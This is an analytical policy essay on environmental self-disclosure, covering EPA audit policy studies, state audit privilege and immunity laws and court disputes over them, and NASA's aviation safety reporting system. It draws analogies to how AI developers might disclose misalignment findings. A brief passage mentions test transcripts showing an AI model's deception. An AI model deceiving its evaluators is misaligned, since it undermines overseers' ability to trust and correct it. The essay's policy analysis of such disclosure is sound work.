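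Stretesky found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased use of the policy. Company size and the type of violation did matter, with large companies disclosing more. Stretesky concluded that regulators can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

The choice of comparison group could explain the conflict. Stretesky compared disclosers with companies that the EPA had caught, usually through an inspection, and this comparison can hide a real effect of inspections on disclosure. Suppose 1,000 firms have violations, the EPA has recently inspected 200 of them, and an inspection doubles the chance that a firm discloses, from 2.5% to 5%. Ten of the inspected firms and 20 of the others then disclose, so a third of the disclosers have had a recent inspection, compared with a fifth of all the firms.

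Comparing the disclosers only with firms that the EPA has caught could hide the effect of inspections on disclosure. Inspectors tend to return to places where they have found trouble before. If half of the caught firms had an earlier inspection on record, the disclosers would look less inspected than the caught firms, even though inspections had doubled the rate of disclosure.

An earlier study by Stretesky and Jackie Gabriel (2005) supports this reading. Its comparison group was also companies that regulators had caught, in this case breaking the Clean Air Act. But according to Toffel and Short, it found that companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to disclose. An industry's inspection rate gives some indication of the threat a company faces, and depends much less on whether that company has already been caught.

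Studies that compare disclosers with regulated facilities in general can err in the opposite direction, because facilities without violations have nothing to disclose. Inspectors concentrate on large, complex sites, which probably break more rules and so have more to disclose. This would produce a link between inspections and disclosure even if fear had prompted nobody to come forward. Stretesky's design avoids this problem because every company in it had at least one violation.

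Stafford's hazardous waste study has the same weakness, as Stafford acknowledges, but it separates the effects of recent and long-term inspection. Facilities inspected in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose. About 89% of facilities had received no inspection in that time. For an otherwise typical facility, having received one roughly doubled the chance of disclosure, from 0.02% to 0.04%. An inspection in the year of the disclosure made no significant difference by itself. Firms may therefore be responding more to a standing expectation that inspectors will come than to a recent visit.

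The evidence favours a link between pressure and disclosure. Three of the four studies found one, and the fourth used a comparison group that would make a link hard to detect. The strength of the link is uncertain because nobody has fully separated the effect of fear of getting caught from the effect of having more violations to disclose. If the link is real, leniency alone may do little to encourage disclosure of AI misalignment findings where no outsider inspects a developer's test records.

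### Fewer inspections after disclosure

The EPA doesn't promise disclosers any relief from inspections, and its staff disagree about how to interpret a disclosure. Toffel and Short spoke to one inspector who would be less suspicious of a firm that had disclosed a violation and another who would be more suspicious, reasoning that a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A former EPA lawyer told them the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag".

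Inspection records suggest that facilities that disclose violations are inspected less often afterward. Stafford estimated that a disclosure in 2001 reduced the probability of a hazardous waste inspection in 2002 by four-fifths on average. For a typical facility, the probability fell from 1.87% to 0.04%.

In the 2008 version of their study, Toffel and Short examined Clean Air Act inspections, matching 688 facilities that had disclosed with about 19,300 that had not. Each discloser's matches were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. They followed the facilities for up to five years and found that inspections of disclosers fell by 17% relative to the matched group.

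The two studies disagree about who benefits.

| | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste: chance of inspection in 2002 without a disclosure | 1.57% | 15.33% |
| Hazardous waste: chance of inspection in 2002 after a disclosure | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Clean Air Act: change in inspections after a disclosure | 23% fewer | no significant change |

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the benefit. In the hazardous waste study, the chance of an inspection fell by more percentage points for the facility with a poor record because it started higher, but it fell by more than 90% for both groups. This still conflicts with the air pollution study, in which researchers detected no benefit for facilities with poor records.

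The programmes have different inspectors, and one study looked only at the next year while the other covered several. The size of the hazardous waste estimate is also open to doubt, because it is based on 325 disclosers and assumes that a state law giving disclosers immunity affects whether a facility discloses but not whether inspectors visit. When Stafford restricted the analysis to about 35,000 large waste generators, the estimated effect was similar but statistically significant only at the 10% level.

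If disclosure does reduce inspections, firms could abuse it. Pfaff and colleagues suggest that some might disclose many minor violations as a "red herring", to satisfy the regulator's desire to enforce and draw attention away from something worse. Their conversations with EPA staff about this were inconclusive. Stafford's theoretical model shows how a firm could benefit from abusing disclosure. The EPA inspects firms on a target list more often, and a firm can get off the list by disclosing an accidental violation. If controlling its pollution is expensive, the firm may prefer to disclose a leak, face fewer inspections and keep polluting deliberately.

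This abuse couldn't have done much damage at 2001 disclosure rates. Only about 5 in every 10,000 hazardous waste facilities disclosed anything that year, and nearly nine in ten had gone five years without an inspection, so a firm could usually avoid inspectors without disclosing. The danger would be greater in a scheme with frequent inspections and many disclosures, where an exemption would be worth more.

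### Do disclosers behave better afterwards?

In the 2011 version of their study, Toffel and Short found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. They concluded that regulators had been right to inspect these firms less. The finding suggests that firms did not commonly use disclosure as a cover, since their pollution should then have risen when inspections became less frequent.

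The 2008 version measured pollution by accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, because regular audits ought to catch the worn equipment and poor housekeeping that cause them. Releases fell by 20% at facilities that had disclosed, relative to the matched group, which is 0.35 fewer releases a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7. The odds of having any release in a given year fell by 43%.

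When Toffel and Short split the sample, they found these gains only at facilities with clean records, meaning no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the disclosure or the two years before. Releases fell by 23% at those facilities and by 7% at facilities with poor records, and the smaller drop could easily be chance. Toffel and Short conclude that self-policing can help good facilities do better but "can't make a bad apple good". This slightly overstates their evidence. A test of the difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual standard for significance, so a smaller benefit at poor-record facilities remains possible.

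Accidental releases are a better measure here than recorded violations. A facility that gets fewer inspections will have fewer violations on its record even if its behavior hasn't changed. In their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short found that disclosers' compliance records improved, but they also raised the possibility that inspectors go easier on firms that have cooperated. Facilities report accidental releases themselves, so a drop in inspections doesn't automatically lower the count, although a plant under less scrutiny might report less carefully.

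Even with a good measure, it is hard to show that disclosure caused the improvement, because firms choose to disclose, and whatever led them to do so may also have led them to pollute less. Suppose a chemical plant hires a new environmental manager, who orders an audit, discloses the violations found and replaces the old valves. Releases fall after the disclosure, but they would have fallen just as much if the manager had replaced the valves without disclosing the violations.

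Toffel and Short's design removes some of this problem. Comparing each facility with its own past controls for lasting differences, such as location and industry. Matching controls for differences in recent enforcement records, and the two groups had similar trends in releases over the two years before disclosure. The design cannot remove the effect of a new manager, a new owner or a larger maintenance budget that arrives at about the same time as the disclosure.

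The study is useful to an inspector deciding which plants to visit, at least for facilities with clean records, because the inspector only needs disclosure to be a reliable sign of fewer accidents, whatever the cause. It is much less useful to an official deciding whether to offer the discount, who needs to know how many accidents the discount prevents.

Studies of whether auditing improves compliance have had mixed results. Michigan firms must give notice of an audit to get immunity for violations it uncovers, so the state has an unusual public record of which facilities audit. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford used this record in a 2011 study of hazardous waste generators and found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance. The same year, Madhu Khanna and a co-author studied facilities owned by S&P 500 companies and found better compliance with the Clean Air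 Act at those whose parent companies said they had an audit programme.

Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, point out that the two results need not contradict each other. The studies differed in whether they covered waste or air, looked at the long term or the same period as the audits, and measured auditing at the facility or the parent company. To explore the last difference, they examined 730 Michigan facilities belonging to 171 firms. In about 90% of the firms, either every facility had given notice of an audit between 1998 and 2003 or none had. This is consistent with a head office deciding for all its plants, in which case an audit at one plant may be better evidence about the company than about that plant. The estimated effect of auditing on air pollution compliance changed when they accounted for how firms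 make these decisions.

These studies count audits rather than disclosures, so they include firms that found and fixed problems without reporting them. They are therefore relevant to the EPA's larger aim of getting more firms to look for violations. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) tested that aim more directly by comparing compliance with hazardous waste rules before and after the EPA introduced the policy. It found no significant effect of the federal policy on overall compliance. Because so few facilities disclosed violations, an effect would have been visible only if the policy had changed the behaviour of many firms that never disclosed any.

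The EPA could have produced better evidence through its compliance incentive programmes. If it had chosen at random which plants in an industry received a letter inviting them to disclose, it could have estimated the letter's effect on accidents by comparing plants that received it with those that didn't. Pfaff and colleagues proposed a different experiment, in which the agency would announce in some areas that disclosure would not affect inspections, then see whether firms there still disclosed minor violations.

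## State audit privilege and immunity laws

The EPA reduces penalties at its own discretion and won't promise to keep audit reports secret. Many states have gone further and written privilege, immunity or both into law. Supporters of these laws often pointed to Coors, the brewer whose self-audit in Golden, Colorado, led to a fine.

### The Coors fine

Regulators had assumed that breweries emitted only tiny amounts of volatile organic compounds, a group of air pollutants. According to the *Reason* magazine article "Tastes Great! More Polluting!", Coors spent 18 months and $1.5 million on its audit and found that brewing beer polluted about 17 times as much as the government thought. No major American brewer had a permit that covered these emissions.

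Coors volunteered the results to the state health department, which fined it $1.05 million in July 1993. Volokh, in *Carrots Over Sticks*, calls this the largest fine Colorado had ever imposed for air pollution and mentions an allegation that the EPA had pressed the state to act. The department later cut the fine to $237,000, but the audit and the fine still cost Coors more than $1.7 million. A rival that had never measured its emissions would have avoided both expenses and given the state no evidence against it.

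*Pollution Absolution*, an article in the Denver newspaper Westword, reports that Coors had backed a Colorado audit-protection bill since 1989, long before the fine. The Denver lawyer who wrote the bill was married to a Coors spokesman and presented the bill as a measure for small businesses. One opponent told the paper that the bill had too few safeguards to stop companies from using the privilege to avoid complying with the law.

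A privilege alone would not have saved Coors from the fine, because the company handed over its results voluntarily, so it would have needed immunity as well. Colorado's 1994 law offers both.

### From Oregon to twenty states

Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in July 1993. It kept audit reports out of state civil and administrative cases and most criminal ones, but gave no immunity (Grayson and Riewer, 1997, *EPA's Audit Policy and State Audit-Privilege Laws*). Colorado's law added immunity from civil and administrative penalties, and from criminal penalties for negligence. It also gave firms up to two years after an audit to correct what they found, compared with the 60 days the EPA normally allows.

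Other states soon followed. *Privilege by Design*, a law review article by Hester, lists eight that passed laws in 1995 and five more in 1996. Alaska's legislature overrode the governor's veto in 1997, and Nebraska and Iowa passed theirs in 1998.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which conservative state legislators and companies draft bills for states to copy, approved its own version in 1996, when the movement was already well under way. It reapproved it in 2013 and 2017. ALEC's *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act* makes audit reports privileged and presumes that a firm is immune if it promptly discloses a violation found in an audit, corrects it and cooperates. The state can still impose civil penalties if the firm broke the law on purpose or failed to correct the violation fully. States can choose whether to include two further exceptions, for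 violations that caused significant harm and for those that gave the firm a significant economic advantage. A state that left them out would have to waive penalties in cases where the EPA would insist on collecting them.

Published counts of these laws differ because some include lapsed laws and some include immunity without privilege. Frey and McCollough's *Cooperation With Government Agencies Under Environmental Audit Privilege/Immunity Laws, Rules, and Policies* (2003) reports that 27 states had passed a law and 23 still had one. Arizona's law never took effect because the legislature didn't approve the funding it depended on, and the laws of Idaho, Montana and New Hampshire had expired. Illinois repealed its law in 2005, which left 22. New Jersey and Rhode Island grant immunity but no privilege, so 20 states have a privilege. Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance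 Audits*, a law firm's article from April 2026, gives the same number. Hester's much higher count of 46 states with some protection includes states where the environmental agency has only a policy, often similar to the EPA's.

### One audit under the Texas act

Under Texas's 1995 Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act, a facility such as a chemical plant must notify the state regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, before starting an audit if it wants immunity. The notice says which operations the facility will audit and when it will begin. The audit privilege applies even without this notice.

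The plant then has six months to finish the audit, unless the commission agrees to extend the deadline. Without a time limit, a firm could say it was always under audit and claim the privilege for almost anything its environmental staff wrote.

In the third month, the auditors find that a storage tank has been venting more solvent than the plant's permit allows. To qualify for immunity, the plant must promptly disclose the violation to the commission in writing, before the commission detects it on its own. The plant has no fixed deadline for disclosure like the EPA's 21 days. It must also cooperate with the commission and correct the violation within a reasonable time.

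If it does all this, the state can't impose a civil or administrative penalty for the violation. In the earlier example of a $500,000 penalty, a plant that met all the EPA's conditions still owed $100,000. Under the Texas act it owes the state nothing, unless the saving was large enough to give it a clear advantage over its competitors. The act gives no immunity from criminal prosecution.

The audit report remains privileged, so an opponent in a state civil case can't obtain it or use it as evidence. The plant can show the report to the commission under a claim of confidentiality without losing the privilege. Showing it to the EPA forfeits the privilege, according to the commission's guide to the act.

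According to Hester, the Texas commission received 2,421 notices of planned audits and 839 disclosures of violations in 2019. In the same period, the EPA's portal received about 500 to 600 submissions a year from the whole country. The comparison is rough, because a single federal submission can cover many facilities, but it suggests that firms in Texas use the act heavily.

Firms made roughly one disclosure for every three notices. Some of the other audits probably found nothing or were still going on at the end of the year. As with the EPA's counts, we can't tell how many firms corrected a violation without reporting it, or how many audits would have happened anyway.

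### What the laws exclude

The privilege doesn't cover information required by other laws, so a plant can't hide its mandatory emissions readings by putting them in an audit report. Stensvaag points out in *The Fine Print of State Environmental Audit Privileges* that this exception could eliminate much of the privilege if lawmakers expanded what firms must report.

Colorado's law also excludes from the privilege anything inspectors observe or measure themselves, anything from an independent source, and documents that existed before the audit. A judge can read an audit report in private and remove the privilege if the firm didn't act promptly to comply, if there was fraud, or if the report contains evidence of a clear danger to the public or the environment. Oregon's law lets a prosecutor obtain a report by showing a compelling need for information that isn't available elsewhere.

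Texas denies a firm immunity for a violation that it committed deliberately or recklessly, or for one that injured someone or created a serious risk of injury. A pattern of repeat violations also disqualifies a firm. ALEC's bill is more lenient toward repeat violations, which it treats only as possible evidence that the firm broke the law on purpose.

Courts and regulators also have to decide how much of an audit the privilege covers. In *Formal Opinion No. 98-3*, Gale Norton (1998), then Colorado's attorney general, argued for a narrow reading. She gives the example of an audit report on a holding tank. The tank's age, 25 years, isn't privileged, but the auditor's judgment that the firm should replace it within ten years is, unless another law requires the firm to disclose that judgment. This distinction would be awkward for an AI developer. A test transcript is a fact and the conclusion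 that it shows deception is analysis, but outsiders would often need the conclusion to understand the transcript.

### The conflict with the EPA

States run many federal environmental programmes, issuing permits and handling most routine enforcement. They need the EPA's approval, which federal law makes conditional on adequate enforcement powers. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a state must be able to impose civil penalties of at least $5,000 a day for each violation. The EPA argued that some audit laws took such powers away, and it threatened to withhold or withdraw its approval. Steven Herman, its head of enforcement, told state officials in 1996 that there was "a bottom line below which no state can go".

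In January 1997 environmental groups petitioned the EPA to take over Colorado's water permit programme because of the state's audit law. The EPA sent the state questions that July, and Norton's opinion of December 1998 sets out Colorado's defence. Norton argued that, despite the privilege, regulators could still obtain every record they could have demanded before the law. The EPA cited the Clean Water Act, which lets inspectors copy "any records", but Norton replied that this must mean records the programme requires. Otherwise, she argued, the EPA could seize a firm's letters from its lawyers, which Congress surely did not intend.

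On immunity, the EPA held that a state must be able to penalise any violation, even if it often chooses not to. Norton answered that states need only a general power to fine, and can decide in advance when they won't use it. The EPA's Audit Policy also announces in advance when the agency will waive penalties, so the two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. But an agency with only a policy can make an exception when a disclosed violation turns out to be worse than it first appeared. Under an immunity statute, it can do so only if the legislature foresaw the problem and wrote an exception.

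Frey and McCollough found that by September 2003, 21 of the 23 states with audit laws had amended or interpreted them to meet the EPA's concerns. The EPA's archived web page *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws* describes the amended laws as "corrected". Grayson and Riewer report that the EPA asked Michigan, Texas and Idaho to change their laws before it would approve their programmes under the Clean Air Act. It wanted the states to keep the power to recover what firms gained by not complying. Michigan and Texas amended their laws in 1997 to satisfy federal requirements on enforcement and public access to information (Stoner and Miller, 1999, *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*).

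Hester notes that the EPA has never withdrawn a state's programme because of an audit law. Withdrawal would have burdened the agency, which would have had to issue the permits and carry out the inspections itself. The threat still worked, perhaps because uncertainty about who was in charge of permits would have hurt the companies that had lobbied for the laws.

State immunity did not reduce the risk of EPA scrutiny for companies that relied on it during this period. Knight, in *Encouraging Regulated Entities to Comply with Federal Environmental Mandates*, reports that the EPA sent threatening letters to five Texas companies in December 1996 and January 1997, shortly after they had disclosed violations to the state, and requested information about what they had disclosed. Denver's water board had a similar experience after using Colorado's law.

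### Why the privilege often fails in federal court

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the owner of a wood pellet factory in Woodville, Texas, in federal court for violating the Clean Air Act. It demanded that the owner's consultants hand over the results of stack tests, which measure what comes out of a factory's chimneys. The owner replied that the tests were part of an audit and were therefore privileged under the Texas act.

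In August 2021 Judge Michael Truncale ordered the owner and its consultants to produce the tests (*Sierra Club v. Woodville Pellets, LLC*, published by FindLaw). He assumed that the tests were part of an audit and that Texas courts would protect them, but federal courts apply state privilege rules only to claims that arise under state law. The Sierra Club's claims all arose under a federal statute, so the owner had to persuade him to recognise a new federal privilege.

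Judge Truncale applied a test from an earlier case that requires a party to meet four conditions, and found that the owner met none.

- The communication must have begun in the confidence that nobody would disclose it. The owner could not have had that confidence, because the EPA was always free to ask for the tests and no federal court had ever applied the Texas privilege in such a case.
- Confidentiality must be essential to the relationship, here the one between the factory and the state regulator. The judge noted that more than 10,000 organisations had disclosed violations to the EPA, which offers no privilege.
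- The community must want to foster the relationship. The judge thought that residents had a right to know about violations where they live.
- Disclosure must do more harm to the relationship than good to the lawsuit. The judge thought the harm would be small. Secrecy, on the other hand, would weaken the right of citizens to sue polluters, which the Clean Air Act gives them.

The reasoning on the second condition is the least convincing. The EPA's figures show that many firms disclose violations without a privilege, but not how many more would audit with one. Most of those disclosures concerned paperwork, while the Woodville tests measured emissions, which firms have much stronger reasons to hide.

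Other federal courts have disagreed about whether to protect self-critical reports without a statute. Adams and Reese cite a 1994 Florida ruling that protected a company's studies of past pollution and a 2022 New York ruling that refused to protect environmental compliance audits. Hester argues that federal courts should recognise an audit privilege because nearly every state now protects audits in some way. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1996 when it recognised a privilege for psychotherapists' conversations with patients. But all 50 states had laws protecting those conversations, whereas fewer than half have an audit privilege, and the responsible federal agency opposes it.

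The state privilege still applies when a neighbour sues a factory under state law, and Hester argues that it should also apply when a state enforces its own version of a federal programme. But a firm commissioning an audit doesn't know who will sue it, or under which law. Adams and Reese therefore advise companies to inspect informally and fix what they find before they commission a formal written audit. This reduces the risk of creating evidence, but it leaves the first and possibly worst findings unrecorded.

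### The 1998 survey of factories

The National Conference of State Legislatures, which provides research and training to state lawmakers, tested whether the laws had led to more audits. The EPA paid for the study but did not design the questions or write the report. Interviewers surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories in 35 states. Each factory had a major air, water or waste permit and reported its toxic releases to the EPA. The states either had no audit law or policy or had one that was at least two years old.

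| | States with an audit law | States with an audit policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Factories that audited at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

None of the differences in auditing between the groups was statistically significant. Among managers who knew their state had an audit law, 62% said it had not affected their audit programme and 27% said it had had a minor effect. About 90% of auditing factories said a very important reason for auditing was to find and correct violations before inspectors did. Even in states with audit laws, 47% of the factories that did not audit cited the fear that regulators would obtain the report and use it against them.

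Stoner and Miller, two EPA officials, conclude that the supposed benefits of the laws "simply do not exist", but the survey can't support so strong a claim. If the three groups were about the same size, the survey could easily have missed a difference of fewer than six percentage points between two of them. About three-quarters of these factories were already auditing before most of the laws passed, which left little room for improvement. The sample mostly left out small businesses, which Colorado's bill was meant for, according to its author. And 59% of the factories the researchers approached did not take part.

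The survey also counted audits without measuring how thorough or candid they were. A privilege might lead auditors to write "this tank will fail within a year" instead of "recommend further review" without changing the number of audits. Factories in states with audit laws were also no more likely to have disclosed a violation than factories elsewhere. Supporters of the laws will find this harder to explain than the audit counts, because immunity is supposed to make disclosure safe.

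Stoner and Miller contrast this with two EPA campaigns that combined leniency with a threat. Under its programme for small steel mills, the EPA wrote to 22 companies in 1996, and 12 disclosed violations. In Missouri, it gave rock-crushing companies three months to come forward about missing emissions tests, and 45 companies paid an average of about $20,000 each. The last of the companies that stayed silent settled for about $400,000. Neither campaign had a comparison group, but 12 out of 22 is a high disclosure rate for this field.

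### Effects on pollution

Guerrero and Innes compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states before and after each state changed its law, using data from 1989 to 2003. They controlled for lasting differences between states and industries and for national trends. They distinguished three kinds of protection: privilege, complete immunity, and milder penalty reductions modelled on the EPA's policy.

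| Protection | Change in emissions, basic model | Change in emissions, model that includes the previous year's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | 15.7% lower | 8.1% lower |
| Complete immunity | 11.7% higher | 4.5% higher |
| Penalty reductions for small businesses only | 8.7% lower | 11% lower |

Government inspections followed the same pattern, falling where states had privilege or limited penalty reductions and rising where they had complete immunity. In terms of their model, Guerrero and Innes think that under privilege the gain from more auditing outweighs the harm from firms taking less care, but that under complete immunity it does not, and inspectors have to compensate with more inspections.

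Nearly every state with complete immunity also has a privilege, so the two effects partly cancel out. Together, the estimates suggest that emissions fell by about 4% in a state that adopted both. The separate estimates are also less certain than they appear in the table. Of the 26 states with either protection, four had privilege alone and two had immunity alone. The study relies heavily on those six states to tell the two effects apart, so any other change in them during the 1990s could distort the result.

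A fall of 8% to 16% is also hard to reconcile with the 1998 survey. If privilege didn't lead more factories to audit, it would have had to make existing audits much more effective or work mainly on firms the survey missed. The emissions study has the advantage of measuring pollution, which the laws were supposed to reduce. But states chose whether to pass these laws, and states where industry was already becoming cleaner may have been more willing to trust companies.

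Research on disclosure is more favourable to the laws than the survey was. Guerrero and Innes cite a 2006 study by Stafford, which found that self-policing policies generally made facilities more likely to disclose violations. Overall, the evidence gives some support to privilege and limited penalty reductions but none to complete immunity, and the support for privilege comes largely from one study.

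### Supporters' replies

Supporters say that governments can't find most violations without help. Norton told Congress in 1998 that "there are simply not enough inspectors to go around". *Environmental Audits*, a defence of Colorado's law by the Independence Institute, a think tank in the state, argues that the federal government's insistence on being able to use audit reports discourages many firms from auditing at all. If that is right, prosecutors lose very little through the privilege, because the evidence it hides would not otherwise exist.

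Stoner and Miller reply that the EPA has rarely used audits in enforcement, so the fear is mostly a matter of perception. Hester counters with the 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, in which 12% of firms said that state or federal regulators had used audit results against them after they volunteered the information. Among companies that didn't audit, 20% gave the fear of such use as their main reason.

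Supporters also distrust promises that an agency can break. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, had a policy on self-audits much like the EPA's. In 2010 it sought up to $3 million in fines from BP over an Ohio refinery, using the company's safety audits to identify the violations. A judge later found OSHA had blatantly broken its policy, but the case went ahead with smaller fines. A statute would have given BP a stronger defence.

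Hester adds that nearly two decades of state privilege laws had not weakened enforcement or the public's access to information, but concedes that experience can also be used to argue against privilege, because auditing has also flourished under the EPA's policy, which offers none.

### The cost of secrecy to neighbours and whistleblowers

People who live near a factory or work in it may need an audit report more than the regulator does. In the 1990s, two campaign groups, Communities Concerned about Corporations and Good Neighbor Project, objected that the laws would keep audits secret from communities and workers as well as from government. In Norton's example, neighbours could find out that the tank is 25 years old but not that the firm's own auditor wants it replaced. If the tank later leaked into their wells and they sued under state law, the auditor's opinion could be the best evidence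 that the firm knew of the danger.

The privilege can also silence people inside the firm. Under ALEC's bill, nobody who conducted an audit can be forced to testify about the privileged parts of it. Revealing a report in breach of the bill's rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $25,000, and courts must exclude evidence derived from the leak. The bill doesn't say whether this applies to an employee who takes a report to a journalist, but such an employee would have good reason to worry. Stensvaag found penalties for unauthorised disclosure in some of the state laws too. A similar clause for AI would be especially damaging because outsiders depend heavily on leaks and whistleblowers to learn of misalignment findings.

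A dispute in Austin shows that a company can claim the privilege against a public request even when the regulator already has the report. In January 2022 Samsung discovered that wastewater had been leaking from its chip factory there. It notified the state commission, repaired a faulty pump and hired consultants to study the ecological effects. Samsung gave the commission one finished report and one draft, and the commission attached both to its investigation report. When a journalist asked for the two documents that June, Samsung claimed the audit privilege.

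The Texas attorney general decided that the commission had to release the reports. State rules required Samsung to respond to the leak, so the attorney general concluded that the study wasn't voluntary and didn't count as an audit. A trial court agreed. Samsung Austin Semiconductor (2025) appealed in a brief filed in December 2025, three and a half years after the journalist's request. It argued that no law had required the study, which went well beyond dealing with the leak, and that companies would have no reason to investigate themselves if they had to publish what they found.

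## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and hazards confidentially to NASA instead of to the FAA. The FAA, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pays for the system but normally can't find out who filed a given report. By contrast, a firm that discloses a violation to the EPA or a state regulator is reporting to an agency that could fine it. NASA describes ASRS reports as coming from individuals, not businesses. Airlines that want to disclose their own violations use a separate FAA programme.

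### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility when they misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early to 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Becky Hooey, the director of NASA's reporting system, recalls in her presentation *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021) that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). But the airlines had no system for passing such warnings to one another.

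The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed it because they didn't trust the agency. Eisenbraun's law journal article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew the scheme's promise of immunity after about a year, and later ended the scheme because too few people were reporting. Some people who had contributed to the FAA's work on near collisions also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data.

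By August 1975 the FAA had signed an agreement for NASA to take over the reporting programme. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA as saying that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA researchers who were already studying human error designed the new system, which began operating on April 15, 1976.

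Reporting increased roughly tenfold after NASA began receiving the reports instead of the FAA. The FAA's own programme had also offered to waive discipline, so the increase suggests that people cared who received their reports as well as what protection they got. But the pilots' and controllers' organisations started recommending NASA's programme to their members at about the same time, which may explain some of the increase.

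The FAA had a conflict of interest as well as the power to punish. It runs air traffic control, so many reports are about its own controllers, charts and equipment. In 1979 an aviation magazine described the FAA as "steaming" over a NASA report that contradicted the agency's projections of near collisions. If the FAA had been collecting the reports, it could have decided whether to publish that finding.

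### From the report form to the database

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot, and the aircraft descends 700 feet too low before the crew notices. The first officer describes what happened on a NASA form, online or on paper. The top of the form is an identification strip with the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers. The rest has fields for the aircraft, the weather and the airspace, and space for a narrative.

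NASA stamps each report with the date it arrived and checks whether it describes a crime or an accident. If it does, the report leaves the system with the name still attached. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates accidents, and tells the FAA about both. A warning printed on the form says not to use it for either.

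Two analysts read all the other reports within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data through December 2023. The analysts, mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, look for urgent hazards and for other reports of the same event, such as one from the controller who was watching the first officer's aircraft. NASA keeps a broad classification of every report, but analysts choose only some for detailed coding and the public database.

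An analyst who finds the account unclear can telephone the first officer. In 1979 analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those, or roughly one reporter in nine. Analysts have to call before they return the identification strip to the first officer as proof of filing, because NASA keeps no copy of it.

An analyst then removes other identifying details from the narrative by hand and makes the date and time less precise. Until 1995, NASA also removed the aircraft's make and model. After a final check, the record enters the database and NASA destroys the original, so it has no name to reveal even if someone demands it. This process hides reporters' identities partly because thousands of similar flights take off every day. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a detailed account of a model's misbehaviour could be enough to identify the company.

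If a report describes a hazard that others may meet, NASA issues an alert bulletin for urgent problems or a "For Your Information" notice for lesser ones, without waiting for the report to enter the database. It also discusses some of these hazards in a monthly call with the FAA and others. In one early case, air traffic control cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. This was the second report of the problem. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

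### What the reporter gets in return

Reporters have two protections, which cover different situations. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report, or any information derived from it, in an enforcement action, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The reporter doesn't need a clean record, and there is no filing deadline. The bar covers even deliberate violations that aren't crimes.

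The FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources, such as radar or a complaint. In such cases, the reporter needs the waiver of sanctions in Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA treats filing a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude" and will not impose a civil penalty or suspension if the case meets four conditions.

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
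2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person to have committed a violation in any enforcement action in the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

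The FAA will not learn of the first officer's mistake through NASA. But if a controller saw the descent and told the FAA, the agency can investigate and formally find a violation. The first officer can then produce the stamped strip and avoid a fine or suspension, but the finding stays on record. If the first officer made a similar mistake three years later and filed another report, the FAA still couldn't use the report, but the waiver would not apply because the earlier finding was less than five years old.

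The waiver is also legally weaker than a regulation, because the FAA can change it more easily and the circular carries a notice that its contents lack the force of law. In this respect, the waiver resembles the EPA's Audit Policy. Air traffic controllers don't get the waiver, because the FAA has a separate reporting programme for them.

### Why the FAA narrowed the immunity in 1979

The original terms were much more generous. If anyone reported an incident in time, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved, so a controller could describe a pilot's mistake without getting the pilot into trouble. The FAA had 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether a report existed, and it dropped the case if one did or if it missed that deadline. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

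In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to end what he called "blanket immunity" while keeping reporters anonymous. He objected that people could escape punishment for violations "committed in full public view". The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and Bond said that immunity had blocked another 116. By those figures, immunity had blocked about a quarter of the FAA's cases. He also described an airline that gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

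Bond thought the FAA had little to lose if people stopped reporting. His regional directors had all told him that the system had provided no significant data they didn't already have. He also pointed out that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error, and those people needed immunity less.

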